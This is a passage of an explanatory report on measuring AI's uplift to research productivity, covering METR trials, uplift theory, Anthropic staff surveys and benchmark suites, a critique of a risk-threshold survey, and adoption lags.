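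The model's estimates are another source of error. METR checked them against 34 human estimates and found them usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. When several staff members estimated their own savings, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. If the model overestimated every task time by half, the person with the lowest factor would have saved nothing. The method can distinguish a tenfold saving from no saving, but it is too imprecise to detect effects as small as those in the two trials.

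In the transcripts, the person with the highest time-savings factor had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in the trials worked mainly on one task at a time, so METR thinks its trials may have underestimated what AI can do for people who run several agents. But METR could not establish that running more agents caused the larger savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

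Epoch AI has adapted the method for code contributed to OpenAI's Codex. It warns that some of this code might have been too much work to be worth writing without AI, so the hours needed to write it by hand would overstate the real gain.

### A pilot on a machine learning task

By late 2026 METR had piloted a randomised trial in which everyone used AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

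This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and because METR chose the task, nobody could hold back the tasks that AI does best. But it measures only how much faster people work with one model than with another. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had not sped them up at all. Evaluators could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the results, although the total would still apply only to tasks like the one they used.

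The speedup is also a poor measure of how much better the results were. In optimisation work, improvements usually come more slowly as the work goes on. Suppose that people with the older model had made the script 3.0 times as fast after 4.4 hours and 3.2 times as fast after eight. People with the newer model, working 1.8 times as fast, would reach 3.2 after 4.4 hours, but their script would then be only 7% faster than the other group's.

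Of METR's experiments, this one most resembles AI research, but a program can measure its result, so the gain on research as a whole could well be smaller.

### From software to research

The table converts the experiments' results into speed factors, where a factor of 2 means people finish in half the time. It includes the experiment in which Nadgir and colleagues timed people reproducing published results.

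| Experiment | Comparison | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Developers with AI and without | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Developers with AI and without | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Developers with AI and without | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Nadgir and colleagues, 2026 | Evaluators with GPT-5.4 and without generative AI | 2.11 |
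| METR pilot, November 2026 | Participants with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 |

Experiments with newer models tend to show larger gains, which is consistent with scores having some predictive value. But the people and the tasks changed along with the models, so the table can't be used to convert scores into speed. Only two of the experiments can be compared with a result for an agent working alone on the same kind of task. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of METR's sample, and developers were slower with AI. In the other, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on CORE-Bench, and people reproducing papers were about twice as fast with it.

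Better models are only one possible reason for that difference. The evaluators who reproduced papers were working with unfamiliar code, whereas METR's developers knew their projects well. In all 25 sessions with the agent, evaluators said it helped them set up the software, which someone who works on a project every day has already done. The agent was also good at getting past obstacles. In 39 cases, an agent and a person ran into the same kind of obstacle on the same paper, and the agent recovered more fully in 11 and the person in six.

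An AI researcher is like the evaluators when she tries out another group's method. She is more like the developers of early 2025 when she changes a training system that she has maintained for years, and she may then gain much less from the same model. A script for a quick experiment also does not need the documentation and formatting that METR's agent neglected, so a larger share of an agent's work may be usable. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more in small, new projects for similar reasons.

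These trials don't cover other parts of research, such as running an experiment and deciding what the result means, because a software task ends when a reviewer accepts the code. The evidence on judging research is less encouraging than the evidence on running code. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI did not improve teams' assessments of whether social science research was reproducible.

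If coding takes half of a researcher's hours and nothing else changes, speeding up her coding by a factor of 1.22, the figure for METR's returning developers, would make her only about 10% faster overall. A factor of 2.11 would make her about 36% faster.

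## What staff report, and why time saved differs from value produced

Those percentages assume that a researcher with faster tools keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever AI has made cheap, and the time they save then differs from the value they gain. METR separates three measures:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they take with AI

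uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with AI

uplift in value = value of the work done with AI / value of the work done without it, in the same hours

Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day if AI did not exist, and new tasks are those they choose to do knowing AI is available, including any they still do by hand.

### Documents and pull requests

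In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request (a proposed change to the code) each take her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day evenly between the two, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks would take eight hours without AI and six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and eight with it, an uplift of 50%.

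The value of her output rose by a factor of between 1.33 and 1.5, as long as doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. With AI she could do 1.33 times as much of the old mix, so she would only change the mix if the new one was worth at least that. Before AI, she could have finished two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but she preferred four documents and four pull requests. Her old output was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new output, so the new output is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

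The exact gain in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so it rises from √16 to √32, a 41% gain.

The gap between time saved and value produced widens when AI speeds up tasks more unevenly. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

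| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Work done without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Work done with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The second engineer could truthfully say that her current work would take three times as long without AI, although she produces only 2.24 times as much value with it.

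Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, where the prices of an old and a new shopping basket set limits on how much better off a consumer is. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the ordering holds for anyone who divides her time to produce the most value, provided that increasing all her work by some proportion increases its value by the same proportion.

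### Work that people do only because it became cheap

Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick and that adds little value. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a technology that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac pays far less than its old price, but is only somewhat better off than she was with the Toyota.

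METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if the website hardly matters to her research.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started making apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had made almost none before, when each would have taken months, and they take this as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort. But this only sets an upper limit on the apps' value. If nobody would spend 300 hours on a piece of work, it is worth less than 300 hours of other work, though it could still be worth 250. For example, checking every transcript from a large experiment by hand might take too long for any research team, yet the check could reveal an error that invalidates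 the result.

How much a time saving is worth therefore depends on how easily the faster work can replace other work. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If AI speeds up tasks that took a share s of someone's time by a factor β, Cunningham gives her total gain as:

new output / old output = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 / (ε − 1))

The next table shows his results for a fivefold speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time. The results depend on whether the tasks took 10% of that person's time before they had AI or after.

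| How easily the tasks replace other work | Gain if they took 10% of her time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of her time now |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 9% | 40% |
| With difficulty (ε = 0.5) | 12% | 26% |
| Enough that her time shares stay the same (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily (ε = 2) | 40% | 9% |

Surveys usually measure how people spend their time now, so the last column applies. In the 40% case, the tasks used to fill 36% of her week, and AI shrank them. In the 9% case, they used to fill only 2%, and she did more of them because each took less time. Both people would report spending a tenth of their time on work that AI makes five times as fast. An interviewer could tell them apart by also asking how they spent their time before AI.

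The ordering of the three measures can also fail, because it assumes that people know where AI helps them. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Suppose the first engineer wrongly believes that AI helps her most with documents. She spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests, and finishes six documents and four pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%. But her new tasks would have taken ten hours without AI, an uplift of 25%, and by METR's formula their value has risen by 22%. Uplift on old tasks is now the largest of the three measures and uplift in value the smallest.

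People also spend time learning to use AI tools, which lowers what they produce today. The gain in value can also be smaller than the uplift on old tasks if each additional piece of output is worth less than the one before. A laboratory that can run only 10 experiments a week gains little from a researcher who can prepare 20.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. One question covered how AI had changed the time their tasks took, and three covered value. For value, METR asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value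 they would have produced without AI.

The median answer was 3 for speed and ranged from 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the question. The theory predicts a gap in this direction if people have moved towards work that AI makes faster. METR had expected a larger gap.

The answers on value were only moderately consistent across questions. The questions about months and fractions should have produced nearly the same uplift, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to give a higher number for copies than for months, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but the answers did not clearly follow this pattern. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents for too many contradictions, such as logically impossible time allocations. METR notes that even perfectly consistent answers would not show that people's perceptions match reality.

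METR therefore looked more closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of output more than its value. It had too little information about the other two.

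The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, university directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used it or OpenAI's Codex reported larger gains.

METR also tested whether people would act on their answers. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. We might expect someone whose output has doubled to give up more, but the employer receives most of the benefit, and METR considers this evidence weak.

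METR's own staff estimated lower value than any other group, and METR leans towards thinking that knowing about its trial made their estimates more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less, or have less freedom to switch to work that suits it. We can't tell which group's estimates were most accurate without a measurement of how much AI helped each group.

### Staff surveys and suite scores at Anthropic

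Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times, asking different questions of different people. In August 2025 it questioned 132 engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work. Anthropic put their average productivity gain at 50%. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, so time saved is a particularly poor guide to the value of that work.

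The surveys in the company's system cards were smaller, with fewer than 20 respondents each for Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (released February 2026), according to METR. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 16 people estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The median was 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times.

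In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated their productivity relative to having no AI, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about 4x. METR describes this survey as a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack.

Anthropic ran its suite of automated research tasks on the same models. The table gives results for the tasks where scores could still rise. The figures for training speed come from a re-run in June 2026.

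| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (best result) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 431× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 16× | 31× | 61× | 70× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 85% |

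Every score in the table improved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and so did the productivity that staff reported. This is encouraging for the suite, but two surveys are very little evidence, and they are hard to compare. A LessWrong commenter calculated that reported productivity had risen by 59%, from 2.52 to 4, but 2.52 is an ordinary mean and 4 is a geometric mean. When answers vary, their ordinary mean is higher than their geometric mean, so the rise was probably larger, if the answers of 16 people and 130 people are comparable at all.

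The June re-run was needed because earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the measured speed. Correcting this raised Mythos Preview's result by 43% and left Opus 4.5's almost unchanged, so the ratio between them rose from 2.6 to 3.7. Scores that shift this much can't be used to detect any plausible error in a staff survey.

When Anthropic assessed whether Mythos Preview could replace its researchers, the model had passed the level that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work on both the kernel and the forecasting task. But in a survey of 18 staff, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Respondents said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*,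 by thezvi, discusses a fuller version of the survey that Anthropic published later, in which staff gave Mythos almost even odds on ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage well-specified ones.

Anthropic relied on its staff's experience because the suite could no longer rule anything out. It gave fewer numbers for later models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mainly in carrying out engineering rather than research judgement, but was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress. It kept most of the underlying measures private for competitive reasons. Anthropic had stopped running the old suite by Mythos 5.1. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release and expected it to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had, but suspected that the fourfold estimates for Mythos Preview were too high.

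### METR's criticism of the February 2026 survey

Anthropic relied on the Opus 4.6 survey once the model had saturated the company's suite. In that survey, Anthropic also asked the 16 respondents whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR saw the questions and, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to how Anthropic asked them.

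The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 1% would have given the same result as 16 who each thought it was 49%. Respondents read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The label on the key question also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged people to rate the model lower.

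Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. However, following up only on answers that implied a higher risk could lower the reported risk but not raise it.

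These flaws would make a model look less capable, whereas people tend to overstate how much AI helps their own productivity, so a single correction for survey bias can't work for both kinds of question. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, details of how long people had used the model, and either an answer option below 1% or letting people enter their own percentage.

### What a true fourfold gain would imply

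Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview seriously and that the estimate was consistent with its own experience of the model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered what would follow if the claim were literally true. He interpreted it as researcher uplift, meaning that AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, without any AI.

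Greenblatt models the pace of AI research as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the pace. He attributes two-thirds of the improvement in models to research and the rest to larger training runs, which gives:

pace of capability progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

This would be close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. It would also have moved Greenblatt's median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to about 1.3, mainly because so large a gain would mean that models were already much further along than he had thought.

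He considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely. He guessed a factor of 1.55, up from 1.3 with Opus 4.5, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the public models. By his formula, a factor of 1.55 would make progress about 18% faster. He called the estimate imprecise and said he had low confidence in it. The result also depends heavily on the formula's exponent. He finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and across that range a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

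Anthropic agreed that progress had not doubled, but for a different reason. It said that doubling the pace would take an uplift of around 40, about ten times what staff reported. Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough, and he puts the figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8. If research accounts for two-thirds of progress, as he assumes, Anthropic's figure implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, which is below his range. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its figure of 40. The same survey result would be alarming with Greenblatt's exponent but fairly harmless with Anthropic's.

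By April 2026, Anthropic's capability index had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend, but this did not settle whether AI was speeding up research. The people responsible for the gains told Anthropic in interviews that AI had given them no significant help, and the models available while they were working were weaker than Mythos Preview.

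Later models provide a better test, since Anthropic could use Mythos Preview to build them. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, with no sign of further acceleration. This is weak evidence against a large effect. The old trend was about 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic statement quoted under *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post. A pace 1.75 times as fast would add only about 2.5 extra points over three months, and the confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is more than ten points wide.

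Several replies on LessWrong tried to reconcile the high survey figure with slower progress. One commenter argued that a laboratory's tightest bottleneck limits its progress. If AI widens that bottleneck fourfold, progress speeds up only until another bottleneck limits it, even if most employees truthfully report a fourfold gain. The commenter had also noticed that people who have just received a new model think of the tasks it has sped up and overlook those that now hold them back. Greenblatt agreed that bottlenecks matter but doubted that they were the main explanation. Another reply pointed out that a company can move staff and money to its bottlenecks.

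Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower estimate in a podcast that February. He put the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of progress, 15–20% would correspond to a researcher uplift of about 1.4 to 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula.

Staff may have answered a different question from the one Greenblatt considered. They could have read "relative to zero AI assistance" as asking how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. METR suspects that people read Anthropic's surveys this way. In METR's own survey, value uplift was about half to two-thirds of speed uplift. At that ratio, a fourfold speed uplift corresponds to a value uplift of 1.9 to 2.7.

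People may also overestimate the time they save. Developers in the early-2025 trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, about a third less than they thought. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their value uplift would be between 1.3 and 1.8, a range that includes Greenblatt's 1.55. This check is rough because both corrections come from different people doing different work.

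Anthropic had its own reasons to be cautious about staff reports. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees credited it with several major research contributions. When the company looked into each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

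### Whether self-reports can validate benchmark scores

To test whether benchmark scores predict research speedup, evaluators need a measure of speedup whose errors are unrelated to the scores. Self-reports are poorly suited to this because the abilities that help a model score well also help it complete impressive tasks in front of users, which raises their opinion of it whether or not they get more done. Employees of an AI laboratory may also have seen the scores before answering.

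When scores and impressions disagree, it is hard to know which to trust. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on it than Opus 5, but staff thought it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be misleading because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. That may be right, but without timing people on the same work, the company could not rule out that its staff were mistaken.

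Errors in self-reports would matter less if people always overestimated by the same factor, because the error would cancel out in comparisons over time. When METR asked respondents the same value question about three dates, their median estimates were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to about 12 hours, or roughly 3.6 doublings. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the value of people's work rose 13% with each doubling.

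The result changes if the people surveyed were as wrong about early 2025 as the developers in METR's trial. Replacing the 1.3 they remembered with the 0.84 measured in the trial, and leaving the 2026 figure unchanged, gives a 27% rise for each doubling. If people were still overestimating by the same proportion in 2026, the rise is again about 13%. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study to have collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows how the error has changed since.

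## Adoption delays and the cost of fitting AI into research work

Comparing a model's horizon with the gains people report in the same month assumes that people benefit as soon as the model reaches a score. A laboratory first has to give its staff access to the model and connect it to private code. The staff then have to learn what the model does well, adapt their tests to it and find time to check what it produces.

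| Source of delay | What it costs | How often a laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal release | Time for testing before staff can use the model | Once per model |
| Access to private code and clusters | Security work, and written explanations of how the code works | Mostly once, with updates as the code changes |
| Learning to use agents | Researchers' time, including failed attempts | Once per person, and partly again with each model |
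| Rebuilt tests and pipelines | Engineering time that would have gone into research | Mostly once, plus maintenance |
| Review | Time to read, check and correct the output | With every piece of work |
| New division of work | Meetings, moves between teams, different hiring | Repeatedly, while models keep improving |

The one-time effort of adopting agents matters less the longer a laboratory uses them. The time needed for review grows with the amount of work the agents produce, so review can permanently limit how much they speed up research.

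### Internal release and access

AI laboratories use their models before the public can. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that in April 2026 the best public models had an 80% horizon of a bit over an hour, and the best internal ones a bit under two hours.

Dating a model's effect on research from its release can cause two errors. Suppose an AI laboratory gives its staff a model in January and releases it in April, and researchers need until July to make full use of it. An outsider who dates the effect from April will credit the previous model with gains the new one produced between January and April. If she also treats the speedup in April as the new model's full effect, she will miss the gains still to come.

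Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's public models might be more useful for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, some outsiders were gaining more from AI than OpenAI's staff. Including unreleased models also raises the estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

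Researchers who have access to a model also need to give it the background that a colleague would have. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. One of them called the lack of this background the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle at the time. Claude lacked much of what he knew about his team's code, and doing a task himself could be quicker than explaining it all. A team that writes such knowledge down can reuse it for later tasks, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

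Agents also need permission to act. If an agent can edit code but can't start jobs on the computing cluster, a person has to launch and watch every experiment. Broader access removes that delay but exposes the laboratory to expensive mistakes. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track what they permit AI systems to do and how researchers spend their time, which would make both the delay and the risk easier to see.

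### Learning to work with agents

In an August 2025 survey for the same study, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. One engineer compared the change to his use of Google Maps, which he at first used only for unfamiliar routes and later for his daily commute.

Usage records also show people delegating more to Claude. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. However, Anthropic's models also improved over those six months, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from staff learning to use them. The survey is also limited because respondents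 were not anonymous and had to remember how productive they had been a year before.

More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Many reasons for keeping a task, such as knowing the code well or relying on unwritten context, resemble the factors that slowed developers in METR's early-2025 trial. People learning to use agents therefore also have to learn which tasks to do themselves.

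Using AI can still take extra time after adoption. Reports of time saved clustered at the high and low extremes, and some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They generally said they had to debug and clean up its code, and work out how it functioned because they hadn't written it themselves. A few had a better reason, such as persisting with problems they would once have abandoned.

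Knowing the subject helps people get more from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the field, and that their sessions succeeded more often. But delegating work can weaken that expertise. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI assistance lowered scores on comprehension tests, except among those who used it for explanations. A laboratory might not notice its staff losing expertise until they had to judge work they no longer understood.

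Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers during Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted through the four-month study, which suggests the early gains weren't just a novelty effect. First use spread mainly through social networks, so two teams with the same model and licence could start benefiting at quite different times.

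### Review and the division of work

Extra time spent on code review can offset much of the gain from faster coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million records of software work from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. When firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

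Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers in 103 software projects and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so Awan attributes this to wider trends. Chen and Stratton's comparison of earlier and later adopters reduces the risk of wrongly attributing such trends to agents, although firms that adopt early may differ from the rest in other ways.

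In October 2026, Anthropic described how waiting for people held up its agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in a session waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, that leaves 20 minutes of agent work, so a model that worked twice as fast would shorten the session only to 90 minutes. The same model would look twice as fast on a task suite, where agents don't wait for people.

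Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If a researcher runs five agents and is fully occupied with the most valuable one, little may be lost while the other four wait. But she can't check everything they write, because in engineering and research, reading a week's agent output would take 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

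Staff therefore build tools to monitor agents, and have agents sort other agents' requests and review each other's output. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and Hochstein puts it at 29% for infrastructure staff. A team can reuse such a tool many times, but must also keep it from wasting effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

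Clean-up after review may be a smaller problem. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the October study, reports that staff deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The engineers were not randomly assigned to these groups, and flawed code may remain because nobody has read it closely.

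Agents also change who does what. Technical staff without management duties spend 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this as a sign that people are doing more of the coordinating and deciding, though the company's growth probably explains some of the increase. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, making good reviewers even scarcer.

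These rearrangements take longer than installing a tool, but they may bring the largest gains. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. If research is similar, measurements taken soon after a model's release will miss the most important effects.

### The productivity J-curve

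The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A technology with uses across the economy, such as computing, brings its benefits only after firms have invested in training and new ways of working. Official statistics mostly don't count these as investments. At first, the time people spend on them seems to produce nothing, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the investments raise output, and measured growth is too high because the statistics leave out the investments that helped produce that output. A graph of measured productivity can dip and then rise, like a J.

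A hypothetical team finishes 100 experiments a month without an agent. It then adopts one, and the model and its benchmark score stay the same for the next six months.

| Month | Time spent adapting | Speed on the remaining work | Experiments finished | Running total compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 70 | −30 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.0 | 70 | −60 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.2 | 102 | −58 |
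| 4 | 15% | 1.2 | 102 | −56 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.4 | 133 | −23 |
| 6 | 5% | 1.4 | 133 | +10 |

An evaluator measuring output in the first month would find that the agent had cut it by 30%, while one measuring in the fifth month would find a 33% gain. Counting only experiments undervalues the early months, when the team was also producing tests and documentation. It also gives the agent too much credit for the later gain, some of which comes from that earlier work.

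If a new model arrived every four months and the team had to restart this process each time, it would average 86 experiments a month and be better off without agents. More plausibly, most of the tests and documentation would also work with the next model, so later dips in output would be small. This seems to be the case at Anthropic, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its staff take on harder problems as soon as a new model is available.

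The evidence is weak that the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial was the bottom of a J-curve, though it looks like one. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool, so any dip must have lasted longer than that.

### Whether organisational change sets the pace

If organisations always adapt slowly, even an excellent benchmark would be a poor guide to the next few years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than how fast capabilities improve. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want such bottlenecks studied and reduced, and criticise people who treat them as the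 end of the discussion.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The November 2026 version gives more attention to AI that automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly on open-ended research, where they see agents' performance falling further behind their performance on checkable tasks.

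Their claim about organisations concerns society as a whole, but an AI laboratory faces fewer obstacles to adoption than a hospital. Anthropic has a few thousand employees, builds the agents itself and needs no regulator's approval to change how it writes code. It also has strong reasons to hurry, and one employee told the company's researchers of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. At Anthropic, agents' working hours first exceeded those of staff in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) surveyed quantitative social scientists and found that regular use of coding agents only doubled between March and October, from 20% to 40%.

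This is good evidence that a laboratory can adopt agents within months, although it comes from a company that sells them. How the laboratory is organised may still matter. Agents spread so quickly at Anthropic that human attention became the bottleneck, and a laboratory can't expand its staff's attention as easily as it can start more agents. Laboratories may also differ in how well they use AI. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was somewhat better adapted to using it than OpenAI, and that Google DeepMind probably made poorer use of it than either. Adoption will therefore probably take much less time in a laboratory than in the wider economy, but review could still limit the gains long after everyone has adopted the tools.

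### What a lag does to prediction

If a laboratory needs six months to get the full benefit of a model, and horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate, the laboratory's current gains come from a model with a horizon about a third as long as the newest model's. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled more slowly, about every seven months on average. At that pace, the older model's horizon would be a little over half as long. The same lag therefore causes a larger error when models improve faster.

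If adoption takes six months, a benchmark score could forecast the speedup six months later very well but the current speedup badly. A forecaster who knew the lag could shift the dates to account for it. But the lag is hard to estimate from trends, because scores and reported speedups have both been rising, and two rising series will match fairly well at almost any lag. Comparing people or firms that adopted the same tools at different times gives a better estimate.

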